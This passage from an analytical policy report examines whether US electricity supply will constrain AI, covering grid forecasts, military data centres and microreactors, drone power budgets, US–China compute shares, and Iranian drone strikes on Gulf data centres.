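Gas turbines are also in short supply. Worldwide orders for them rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. Supplies of transformers and power electronics are strained too, and some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds similar weaknesses in the supply of equipment for on-site and off-grid power, so a company that avoids the grid connection queue may still have to wait for hardware.

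TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports that RAND expects 82 gigawatts of usable capacity from the 300 gigawatts that developers plan to add in the United States by 2030. Half of the planned capacity would be on the grid and half at customers' own sites. RAND reached the lower figure by subtracting projects it expects to fail, plants it expects to retire, and output that can't be relied on at peak times. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, and some other regions may end up with less capacity than they have now.

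The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States will need between 103 and 197 gigawatts more at peak times by 2030. Subtracting RAND's figure of 82 gigawatts leaves a gap of 21 to 115 gigawatts. RAND (2025) warned that AI alone might use up the grid's net capacity by 2030 and that American companies might then build abroad.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could add 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030. The largest part, 65 to 130 gigawatts, would come from better connection rules, such as letting new plants share the connections of existing ones. Even the low total would close most of the gap. But RAND gets both totals by adding up the gains from four sets of reforms, and it warns that faster permits achieve little while the connection queue stays blocked. To reach the high total, nearly all the reforms would have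 to succeed together by 2030.

### Emergency measures and local opposition

In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government support industries it considers essential to defence. According to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026), in one he found that the constrained grid was a growing threat to national defence and declared grid equipment and its supply chain essential. In the other he found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects that defence needs.

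In February the federal government also closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two southern power companies. The Department of Energy says the loans will add more than 16 gigawatts. The government wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, but reactors still under construction in 2030 can't help with a shortage before then.

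Less than three months after the two determinations, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies build. Her order said that New Yorkers should not have to pay for power lines for customers who might never arrive.

PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions up to three years in advance to pay power plants to be available. A forecast of new data centres therefore raises costs before anyone has built them. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the auction for 2027–28, or about $97 for each person in the region. Data centres that were only forecast accounted for $6.2 billion of that increase.

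Sofi points out that this doesn't prove data centres alone raised the price. The monitor assumed the supply of power would stay much the same, and legal limits on the price affected both totals. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) attributes the rise to basing payments on forecasts, because similar growth in other regions has not raised prices in the same way. Ostrovsky gives the example of Texas, which relies less on forecasts and had a much smaller price rise in early 2026 despite its many data centres.

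In March 2026 the big technology companies signed a pledge to provide or buy their own power and to pay for the lines that serve them. Sofi doubts that the pledge settles the matter, because federal regulators oversee wholesale electricity while states oversee what households pay, and nobody has authority over both. Bazilian and Matisek want "Defense Energy Security Zones" with faster federal permits. These zones could shorten the wait for a power line, but someone would still have to pay for the line if the data centre it was built for never opened.

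Sofi also writes that data centres compete with weapons factories for electricity. He cites a CSIS analysis that found PJM's region has 55 per cent of the country's titanium capacity, half of its aluminium capacity and 31 per cent of its steel capacity. Planned data centres there would draw 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 per cent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. In a long war, arms makers would need more electricity from the same grid.

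### The case that power will not hold AI back

Epoch AI thinks people have misread the long stagnation of American electricity supply. The country had no reason to build more, because demand was also flat and prices after inflation hardly moved. It now has a reason to build. Epoch AI assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, a forecast it considers aggressive, and looks for ways to supply it.

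Natural gas is the main one. Two of the three largest turbine makers alone plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. Most will go to other countries or other customers, but AI companies can afford to outbid many of those. They can also buy small turbines derived from jet engines, which may cost 50 per cent more but take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for a large plant. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines next to it. (Ostrovsky notes that nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighbourhoods then rose sharply, the kind of result that makes the next town refuse.)

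The IEA expects less from on-site gas, which it estimates will supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, mostly in the United States. A data centre without a grid connection needs generating capacity 30 to 70 per cent above its demand, because turbines break down and an AI data centre's load can swing by half its capacity within a second. Developers have started work on only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects.

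If Americans keep installing solar panels at the 2024 rate, they will add 200 gigawatts in five years. After applying Epoch AI's discount, that is enough for about 40 gigawatts of data centres. Batteries can store some of that power for the evening, and American battery capacity is growing by about 20 gigawatts a year, but most batteries run down after a few hours. A data centre with its own solar farm and no grid connection might take only two years to build, but it would need about 30 square kilometres of land for each gigawatt of panels. Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt site that would run mainly on solar.

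On-site gas and solar would then provide 55 to 67 of the 100 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from new plants on the grid or better use of the existing grid. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) finds that higher demand from data centres would change the grid's generating capacity very little by 2030. This counts against the idea that a willing buyer can quickly get a new power plant built, at least on the grid.

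Much of Epoch AI's case therefore depends on flexible demand, with data centres using less power during the few hours when the grid is full. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the grid would have room for 76 gigawatts of data centres if they cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent, through partial reductions over about 85 hours. A 1 per cent cut would make room for 126 gigawatts. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a Duke University report, says roughly 100 gigawatts could connect without new power plants or lines.

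AI training can handle power interruptions fairly well, since developers already have to restart large runs when chips fail. Google has agreed to cut its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies fought a plan by PJM that could have made such cuts compulsory for data centres, and Ostrovsky says companies would already be making these cuts if it were easy. An army analysing drone footage during a war could not easily delay the work until electricity demand fell.

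RAND's figure of 82 gigawatts assumes that data centres never reduce their demand. RAND and Epoch AI disagree mainly about this assumption, and a few summers of experience with data centres that can reduce their demand would do more to settle the disagreement than another forecast.

### What efficiency changes

According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. Better algorithms help even more. S&P Global cites research which found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has halved roughly every eight months. Together these gains make a year's improvement of

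1.4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 4,

so a model that took 100 megawatts to train one year would take about 25 the next.

Developers have used these savings to build more ambitious models, so the power needed to train a frontier model has still roughly doubled every year. The same has happened with inference. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer requires.

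Efficiency gains let the leading country do more with a limited grid, but a follower that learns the same methods can reach the leader's present level a year later with a quarter of the power. A large electricity supply can therefore help a leader keep advancing, but it does little to prevent others from reaching any particular level.

### A delay, a higher cost or a ceiling

There is good evidence that limited electricity supply raises the cost of AI, but AI companies can afford the increase. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as its power. If chips cost $10 and power $1, tripling the price of power raises the total from $11 to $13, or by 18 per cent. Companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars would pay that. Households cannot absorb higher bills as easily, and their opposition can lead to a moratorium on data centres.

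The best-supported view is that electricity supply limits AI by delaying construction. Epoch AI expects power problems to add months to construction times, not years. OpenAI's Stargate project will be a fair test of this view. In April 2026 it had 0.3 gigawatts running in Texas, and its owners planned more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

Months may matter more than Epoch AI's tone suggests, because the best Chinese models are themselves only about four to eight months behind. If American AI power would otherwise double every year and every expansion slips by six months, then at any given moment the country has

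1 − 2^(−0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

less AI power than it would have had. Better use of the chips it does have could make up for this. It would still be a noticeable loss to a leader whose whole lead is a matter of months.

The data show no sign that electricity supply will put a hard limit on AI in either country before 2030. The physical limit is extremely remote. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that if the present type of chip were improved to its limits, an energy supply about as large as the world's total consumption could power some ten billion times as much computing each year as it took to train GPT-4. Developers would run out of money, land and equipment long before reaching that amount.

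The exception is AI that improves itself faster than power plants can be built. The leader would then be limited to the electricity it already had, plus whatever it could take from other users, so a delay of a few years in adding supply would in effect cap its AI.

### Chips or power

In the United States, electricity and chips limit AI to a similar degree. Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. The IEA also reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Which shortage a company blames will depend on whether it is waiting for a grid connection to a finished building or for memory.

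Chips limit AI in China more than electricity does. Epoch AI thinks that China has too few chips and that they aren't good enough, partly because of American export controls, and that it would still trail in computing even with unlimited electricity. Worse chips also use more electricity for the same work, which is why ruima writes that China has a "power problem" of its own.

The amount of electricity needed to make up for worse chips depends on how far behind they are. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, a chip design that is n years behind needs 1.4ⁿ times as much electricity for the same calculations. The table shows how much power China would need to match 10 gigawatts of American data centres, assuming that the power used by cooling and other equipment grows in proportion. The last column compares the extra power with the 71 gigawatts that the wind and solar plants China added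 in 2024 could support.

| How far Chinese chips are behind | Power needed to match 10 GW | Extra power as a share of one year's new wind and solar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 GW | 6 per cent |
| 2 years | 20 GW | 14 per cent |
| 3 years | 27 GW | 24 per cent |
| 5 years | 54 GW | 62 per cent |

China could plausibly meet any of these extra demands for power, though the last would take a serious national effort. The United States would find this much harder, because 44 gigawatts is more than half of what RAND expects the country to add by 2030.

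But the calculation assumes that China can get enough chips. Extra power can compensate for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. If an older chip draws as much power as a new one, a three-year lag means that China needs 2.7 chips for each American one, and a five-year lag means 5.4. China currently has trouble getting enough chips of any kind, and the additional chips would cost far more than the electricity to run them.

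This could change if Chinese factories learned to make large numbers of mediocre chips. China could then power them almost as fast as it made them, while an American company with better chips might wait 55 months for a power plant to run them.

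## Power for AI on military bases and in the field

Commercial data centres use most of the electricity behind military AI, because companies train the models there for millions of other customers. The armed forces probably need much less electricity to run those models. A rough calculation is a better guide to that amount than the planned size of data centres on military land, where private tenants would use most of the computing.

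### What targeting and office work might use

American staff can process 5,000 targets a day with computer vision and Claude, according to the official whom Steckler cites. Suppose each target takes 10 kilowatt-hours of computing, enough for tens of thousands of ordinary chatbot answers. The average load is then

5,000 × 10 kWh / 24 hours ≈ 2,100 kW, or 2.1 megawatts.

If the armed forces also run 10,000 drone video feeds through AI day and night, at 1 kilowatt each, the load rises to about 12 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre has nearly 80 times that capacity.

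Office work could easily use more power. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and if each used 1 kilowatt-hour a day, the average load would be 125 megawatts. All these inputs are guesses, and AI agents that work on one request for hours could raise them. But even if the figure for targets and video is ten times too low, that load is only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 can draw.

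Training a frontier model takes far more power, but the Pentagon avoids this by using models that companies have already trained. It would need hundreds of megawatts to train its own, and its budget request could allow for that. The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

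Two commercial projects near El Paso, Texas, suggest how much data-centre capacity $46 billion could buy. WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026) puts Meta's data centre at $10 billion for 1 gigawatt, and Project Jupiter, which Oracle and OpenAI are building, at $165 billion for about 2.45 gigawatts. The money would buy 4.6 gigawatts at Meta's price and 0.7 gigawatts at Jupiter's. The two totals probably don't cover the same things, and chips are the most likely difference. Either amount would be far more power than targeting seems to need.

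### Three gigawatts at Fort Bliss

In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to find sites for AI data centres on military land. XYZ.pl's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* reports that the Air Force has since offered private investors unused land at five installations, and that the Army has made two conditional agreements. The investment firm Carlyle would get 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, on the edge of El Paso, and the data-centre company CyrusOne would get 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* says the companies would pay to build, run and dismantle the sites.

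Carlyle would use most of the computing at Fort Bliss for its own business, and the Army would have a more secure part of the site to itself. Even a twentieth of the site's power would give the Army 150 megawatts, slightly more than the combined loads calculated above for targets, video and office work.

The Army hopes the data centre will start with about 100 megawatts by the end of 2027 and reach 3 gigawatts by 2029. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has 2.9 gigawatts of power plants, and demand from its 460,000 customers has peaked at just over 2.3 gigawatts. At 3 gigawatts, the data centre would need about 30 per cent more power than that peak.

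As of spring 2026, the Army had not decided whether to connect the site to the local grid. Officials thought gas turbines were the most likely source of power. Without a grid connection, the site would need 3.9 to 5.1 gigawatts of turbines, including the spare capacity the IEA recommends for off-grid data centres. A large gas plant takes three to four years from order to operation, so one ordered at the end of 2026 would start between late 2029 and late 2030, which makes the 2029 target look optimistic.

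David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and dean of the Mitchell Institute, argues that data centres are a military necessity. Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, quotes his warning that "a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity could be catastrophic". He reasons that missiles, aircraft, satellites and drones all depend on data, and that whoever can sense, decide and act faster will win. Doing so takes computing power, both to train AI on military data and to run it. He thinks the United States still leads in data centres but that China is catching up quickly.

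The Iran war supports only part of this. A shortage of targets probably did not limit the American campaign, so more computing might not have changed it much. Deptula's argument is also about computing that the armed forces can rely on, but most of the capacity at Fort Bliss would serve Carlyle's customers. A government at war might take over that capacity, which would give the site some value as a reserve.

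Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, makes a narrower case: servers that hold military data, including every soldier's pay records, need protection, and a base already has fences and guards. This is a good reason to put some servers on a base, but it doesn't explain why Fort Bliss needs 3 gigawatts of them.

The first local objection is about water use. In its call for proposals, the Army rates El Paso's water risk as "extremely high", and the wells at Fort Bliss draw on the city's main aquifer. Army officials promise the project will be "water neutral" but have not explained how. The Army and the city's water utility jointly own a desalination plant that might help.

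Burning that much gas would also produce a lot of carbon dioxide. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so 3 gigawatts running all year would emit

3,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.35 ≈ 9.2 million tonnes.

Local governments have struggled to plan for emissions on this scale. *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026) reports that neither plan accounted for three new data centres near the state border. New Mexico can regulate air quality within its own borders, but not at a site a few hundred yards away in Texas.

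Army officials say the project won't affect anyone's water or electricity bills. That is easier to guarantee if Carlyle builds a separate power plant. If El Paso Electric builds one and the data centre then uses less than planned, someone has to pay for the unused capacity.

By November 2026 the Army was asking companies to build power plants at nine bases, with data centres optional. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) lists Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord among the sites. The Army's earlier offers of land had mixed results, partly because developers disliked federal leasing rules and base security, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026).

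A developer must be able to start supplying the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. It also has to find its own customers, because the Army does not promise to buy any of the electricity or computing. An army desperately short of computing would presumably commit to buying some, so reliable electricity seems to be the higher priority at these bases.

### The dispute in Congress

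Members of both parties wanted to know how the data centres would affect local power and water. John Garamendi, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment to the annual defence policy bill that would have required detailed studies of energy, water, noise, light pollution, security and supply chains before the Pentagon signed any agreement. The administration and some Republicans replied that the Pentagon already considers the effects on its bases, and that more procedure would slow the United States in its competition with China.

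In early June the committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centres and approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). But later that month a different House committee added language to the defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centres on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the defence spending subcommittee, called such a review normal oversight.

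Another restriction in the House policy bill, from the Republican Cory Mills, would bar companies that lease Pentagon land from using certain chips and circuit boards made in countries the Pentagon considers security risks. According to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026), the Army warned that this could endanger more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment. At the cost per megawatt of Meta's project and Project Jupiter, $1.3 billion would pay for between 20 and 130 megawatts. If the Army's figure covers all the investment companies had planned by July, it would pay for little more than the first phase at Fort Bliss.

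MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. In the Senate, an attempt to open debate on that chamber's version on 14 July got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, and further motions that month also failed to get the bill to the floor, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed the spending bill, or any of its other regular spending bills, when the fiscal year began on 1 October, so the required scrutiny was not yet law.

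The more general overhaul of federal permitting that President Trump signed on 3 December may matter more. Under it, new data centres must plan to pay for the electricity demand they add or build their own supply. The law also limits who can sue over a project and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

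The environmental group NRDC objected to this before the bill passed, saying in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that judges could no longer halt a project on public land even if the government skipped the required environmental review. An Army lease needs such a review, so opponents of the Fort Bliss project may have lost their best way to delay it.

### What microreactors can supply

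A base can protect its most important equipment with a microgrid, a local network with its own generators, solar panels and batteries that can disconnect from the national grid and keep running. Many microgrids depend on stored fuel, and long outages use a lot of it. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a base would need about 1.9 million litres to supply 20 megawatts for 14 days. The Vanguard USA's *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors* (2026) mentions a proposal called FORTRESS, which would require major American bases to run on their own supplies for 90 days. Supplying 20 megawatts for that long would take more than 12 million litres of diesel.

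Nuclear reactors can run for years without refuelling, so the U.S. Army has started the Janus programme to put small ones on its bases. In August 2026 it chose five companies and promised them up to $2.2 billion between 2027 and 2031. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) says the Army expects this funding and private money together to pay for more than 20 reactors. At least one must be running by 30 September 2028.

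| Base | Company | Plans and progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Bragg | Antares | Three reactors of 0.1 to 1 MW each, planned for 2028 |
| Fort Campbell | BWXT | One 20 MW reactor; construction from late 2028, operation in the early 2030s |
| Fort Hood | General Atomics | A design that can grow from 5 to 20 MW |
| Fort Benning | Radiant | Site survey for three reactors; company plans 15 for the Army by 2030 |
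| Fort Drum | Westinghouse | Zero-power test of its eVinci reactor completed by August 2026 |

Antares has the most detailed early schedule. It ran its first test reactor in June 2026 and plans to generate electricity with a second in Idaho during 2027. The Department of Energy approved the second reactor's safety design agreement in October, but Antares needs further approvals before it can start the reactor. The June test was at zero power, which means engineers started a chain reaction but kept it too weak to produce useful heat. *Westinghouse eVinci Reaches Criticality Milestone at Nevada Test Site* (Patel, 2026) describes another zero-power test, by Westinghouse. These tests confirm the physics of the core, but they don't show that the reactor can power a base for years.

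BWXT's own timetable puts its reactor well past the 2028 deadline. Jeff Waksman, the Army official in charge, sees a "very real chance" that one or more of the other companies will fail, and told reporters that "nobody knows what these microreactors are going to cost", according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026). The Army pays only when a company reaches a technical milestone, so a failure would mainly cause delay rather than financial loss.

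Even if Janus succeeds, it will not power data centres like the one at Fort Bliss. Twenty reactors of BWXT's size would supply 400 megawatts, less than a seventh of the 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss, and the three at Fort Bragg would supply 3 megawatts at most. The Army does not intend the reactors to power a whole base. MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program* explains that bases will stay connected to the grid and use the reactors to keep critical equipment running if the grid fails. That equipment could include the AI, since a single 20-megawatt reactor would cover the 12 megawatts estimated for its work on targets and video.

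Project Pele, an earlier Pentagon programme, aimed to build a transportable reactor of 1 to 5 megawatts for remote bases. At 5 megawatts, it would replace about 34,000 litres of diesel a day. Its builders expect to finish the prototype in 2027, but it will stay at Idaho National Laboratory for experiments and training, and its electricity will not be sold. Military units in the field will depend on fuel deliveries for some years.

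### Command posts, satellite links and Guam

A rack of AI servers drawing 10 kilowatts at a command post would use 240 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 69 litres of diesel. An American M1 tank holds around 1,900 litres, enough to run the rack for about four weeks. Fuel convoys were frequent targets in Iraq and Afghanistan, but AI adds little to the amount they must carry for an armoured brigade. It is a bigger burden for a small unit on an island that gets its fuel by boat or aircraft. A generator also gives off heat and noise that can reveal the unit's position.

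A military unit could run its AI in a distant data centre, but it would then depend on a communications link. Gerald Mako's *The Power Trap* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) classifies military AI by how much power and communication it needs. Software that coordinates a swarm using a preset plan needs little onboard power and little communication. Computer vision on a drone needs steady power but only a limited link. A language model that advises commanders from a data centre needs a constant, fast connection, which in the Pacific usually requires a satellite terminal that also uses electricity.

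Mako thinks systems that switch between the last two arrangements pose the greatest danger. When an enemy jams the link, the computing moves to chips on the drone or vehicle, which drain the battery. He writes that in recent Pacific exercises, drones that used to stay up for hours drained their batteries quickly once this happened. He gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how common or severe the problem is.

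He also says China has put more effort into efficient chips and networks that carry less data, while American planners assume they will have powerful computing and continuous links. If he is right, China could have more working AI at the front than the United States once jamming starts, even with worse models. In that case, comparing the two countries' data centres would overstate the American lead in the field.

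Guam, the American island in the western Pacific with a major bomber and submarine base, has an especially weak power supply. Its grid can't import electricity from neighbours and relies heavily on imported oil. Typhoon Mawar cut power to about 51,000 of some 52,000 customers in May 2023, and repairs took weeks. The whole island uses roughly 250 megawatts at its peak, so even the first 100 megawatts planned for Fort Bliss would equal about 40 percent of Guam's peak use.

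Forces on Guam would do better to keep large models elsewhere and run only essential ones locally. They would then need a few megawatts of reliable backup power and a data link to the mainland.

### AI on a drone's battery

Drone designers have to share out a small allowance of size, weight and power. Take a small drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 200 watts. It can fly for

100 Wh / 200 W = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

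Adding a 15-watt AI processor to a drone that draws 200 watts raises the load to 215 watts and shortens the flight by about two minutes, to about 28. Those two minutes are worth losing if the processor lets the drone finish its attack after the radio link fails. The same processor would cut running time by a much larger fraction on a machine that otherwise uses little power.

| Machine with a 100 Wh battery | Load without AI | Running time without AI | Running time with a 15 W processor |
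|---|---|---|---|
| Small hovering drone | 200 W | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Light winged drone | 40 W | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Ground sensor | 2 W | 50 hours | 5 hours 53 minutes |

Carrying an onboard processor can take more of a hovering drone's power than running it. The power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. If the processor, its casing and its cooling add 10 per cent to the drone's weight, the power the motors need rises from 200 watts to 200 × 1.1^1.5 ≈ 231 watts. The processor itself uses another 15 watts, which brings the total to 246 and limits the flight to just over 24 minutes. A bigger battery would restore some of the flight time, but it would also add weight.

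On-board AI can save power if it replaces a data link. A drone without it has to send video continuously to a person or a distant computer. A drone that analyses its own video can send a short message when it finds something. If the processor draws A watts, the radio draws R watts while transmitting, and the drone now transmits for only a fraction d of the time, it saves power when

A < (1 − d) × R.

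A 15-watt processor that lets a radio stay off 95 per cent of the time saves power only if the radio draws about 16 watts or more. The hovering drone gains half a minute of flight time if its video link draws 20 watts, but loses more than a minute if the link draws 5 watts. The savings are much larger for an unmanned boat or a remote sensor with a satellite terminal. If the terminal draws 60 watts, it and the processor together average 18 watts, 70 per cent less than the terminal would use running continuously.

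Jamming removes this saving if the radio keeps trying to reconnect while the processor is running. The light winged drone with a 20-watt radio flies for 100 minutes without on-board AI, 80 minutes with the processor also running, and 50 minutes if it has to run a larger model on a 60-watt chip. A loss as sharp as the one Mako describes is therefore plausible for light drones with chips that draw a lot of power, but not for the small hovering drones common in Ukraine, whose motors use most of the battery.

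Mako proposes that the Pentagon approve an AI system only if it performs acceptably when power or communications fail. Designers would then have to choose smaller models and more efficient chips from the start, and put the radio in sleep mode when there is nothing to report.

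## Where computing and power stand, and how they can be cut off

A drone can carry its own chip, but the largest AI models run in data centers, which cannot be moved. Data centers depend on landowners, electricity suppliers and chip sellers, who may be in different countries.

### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs and production data up to mid-2026. Epoch AI's older count of AI supercomputers put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for China from such counts as a minimum, because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

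Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Researchers usually measure compute in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs data missed all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 15 per cent than 10.

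The American share of new compute is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China got 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip there is at best half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

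An American lead of about seven to one sounds overwhelming, but total compute is also growing very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If China's compute grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in

12 × ln(7.2) / ln(3.3) ≈ 20 months.

If compute only doubled each year, the same ratio would mean a lag of 34 months. An electricity shortage that slowed both countries equally would therefore lengthen the time China needs to reach the present American level. Both lags are much longer than the four-to-eight-month gap between the two countries' models, which suggests that Chinese developers get more out of each chip or learn a lot from American models.

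### Who controls a data centre abroad

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute is in other countries, and customers anywhere can rent it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) therefore warns that a system's location does not determine who uses it.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate activities that happen in a country from those its companies carry out elsewhere. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while four activities take place on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection proves the government is in control.

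Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows how control can be divided.

| Party | At Stargate UAE | What it can do | What it cannot easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Cut the power or seize the machines | Replace the chips as they age |
| Builder and operators | G42, with OpenAI and Oracle | Decide who gets computing time | Run the site against the host's wishes |
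| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Stop deliveries, repairs and software updates | Take back chips it has sold |
| State that licenses exports | United States | Forbid deliveries or attach conditions | Enforce the conditions on foreign soil alone |

The host and the builder, G42, are nearly the same party here, because the Emirati national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls the company. The United States had the stronger position when it made the deal with the Emirates. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reports that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips.

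Once chips arrive in a host country, that country has more power over them than the United States does. But if the world's compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a host that gets no new chips for a year will have only 30 per cent of the compute it would need to keep its share. Export licences are therefore a strong form of control while growth is fast. If growth stopped, a host could ignore US demands and lose little, because it would still have its existing chips.

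### The Gulf campuses and the Iran war

Gulf states have money, land and a lot of energy, although most Emirati electricity comes from gas, nuclear and solar power, not oil. UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* ("From oil to artificial intelligence") reports that the four reactors at Barakah supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Data centres let the Gulf sell energy as computing, which travels by cable instead of tanker, but the heat raises cooling costs. Rod Solaimani of OpenAI told the Emirati state news agency that talks began in 2023 by asking whether there would be enough chips and energy (WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026)).

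The Emirates planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus on 26 square kilometres. Its first part, Stargate UAE, would cost $30 billion and draw 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That is about what the Barakah nuclear plant produces, so the Emirates would have to build a good deal of new generation even though it exports energy. Saudi Arabia is planning up to 500 megawatts of data centres with Nvidia.

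In March 2026 Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, confirmed direct hits on two of its sites in the Emirates and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. AWS had first described the trouble as a local power problem, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*.

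Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* lists the services that failed or ran badly, including rented servers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage their systems. The failures spread because many AWS services depend on its storage and one of its databases. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that some banks also had trouble.

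AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are separate enough for one to take over if another fails. This works well against fires and equipment faults, which rarely strike two zones at once, but an enemy can target several. In the Emirates, the drones put two of three zones out of action. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

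AWS said in March that recovery would take at least a day. In September it admitted that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had moved in time, because AWS began telling them to leave after the first strikes. Customers with a copy elsewhere kept their data, but the region still lost the computing capacity.

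These were general cloud sites, so their loss is only indirect evidence about AI. After the March strikes, the American air campaign continued at hundreds of targets a day and did not visibly depend on computing in the Gulf. But the strikes show that a much weaker state can carry out the kind of open attack on data centres that deterrence by sabotage would rely on.

In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target and published a map. Six people told Reuters the Emirates was revising its plans. Most of the 5 gigawatts would probably go to sites across the country, some of them underground. The most sensitive sites, such as those holding military data, might be built inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, behind drone and missile defences. G42 says work is going as planned. Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost or how long they would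 take.

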